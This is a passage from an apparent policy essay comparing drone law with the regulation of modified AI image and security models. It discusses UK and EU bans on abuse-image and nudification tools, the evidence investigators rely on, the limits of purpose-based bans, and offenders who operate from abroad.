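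The nearest AI equivalents concern sexual images. As introduced in 2025, the UK's Crime and Policing Bill made it an offence to make, adapt (which includes fine-tuning), possess or supply an AI tool designed to produce sexual images of children, with up to five years in prison. In December 2025 the UK government also promised to ban tools that make fake nudes, and the EU agreed in May 2026 to ban nudification apps. These measures would apply before anyone publishes a picture, so they would cover people who make the tools, whom the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not cover.

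Investigators can see a gun on a drone, but they have to infer what a modified model is for. The best evidence is usually what the publisher wrote. Someone who uploads an adapter with a name and sample pictures that advertise undressing women has more or less admitted its purpose. Police who seize the modifier's computer may also find the training images. Without either kind of evidence, they would have to run the model to see what it makes, and generating abuse images is itself a crime. The UK government proposed in November 2025 to let authorized testers run such tests legally.

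A careful offender can avoid the ban by keeping the tool general. A general-purpose image model without safeguards is the equivalent of the bait hook. Many people use it harmlessly, including to make legal adult art, but someone may use it for abuse. A ban on every model that could produce illegal images would cover a large part of the image models hobbyists share.

US wiretap law bans devices that are primarily useful for secret interception, and copyright law bans tools made mainly to break copy protection. Courts can apply such tests to tools with little lawful use, such as nudification apps. But a model that is good at finding software flaws has substantial lawful uses. The GLM-5.2 file that helped Hugging Face's defenders could also have helped an intruder. A ban based on purpose would work badly for such models, and not much better for biology.

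### Offenders who are far away

Police can usually expect a drone pilot to be nearby, but that may change. According to Small Wars Journal, Raia, a senior FBI official, warned that newer drones can be controlled through mobile phone networks, so someone overseas could fly one over an American city. He also said it took a parent's tip for investigators to uncover an alleged plot to attack a martial arts event at the White House with explosive-laden drones. No signal or register would have helped, since the alleged plotters had not yet flown.

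People who modify AI models are already in that position. A modifier can publish under an invented name from a country whose police have no interest in the matter. A ban on possession, like the UK's, partly solves this problem because it also lets local police arrest people in their own country who download the tool. It suits cases involving abuse images, where the user is often an individual keeping files on a computer, but it would do little against a foreign ransomware gang, because the users are abroad too.

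Punishment also undoes less of the harm when the offence is publishing a model. The Super Scooper was flying again after four days, and the court could calculate the cost of the damage. A judge can jail someone who publishes a modified model but cannot get the copies back, and nobody could calculate what the offender should pay for them. For tools that many people can make, the ban will probably affect companies most. Authorities can find and fine hubs, app stores and payment firms, and these companies can remove an illegal tool without waiting for police to learn who made it.
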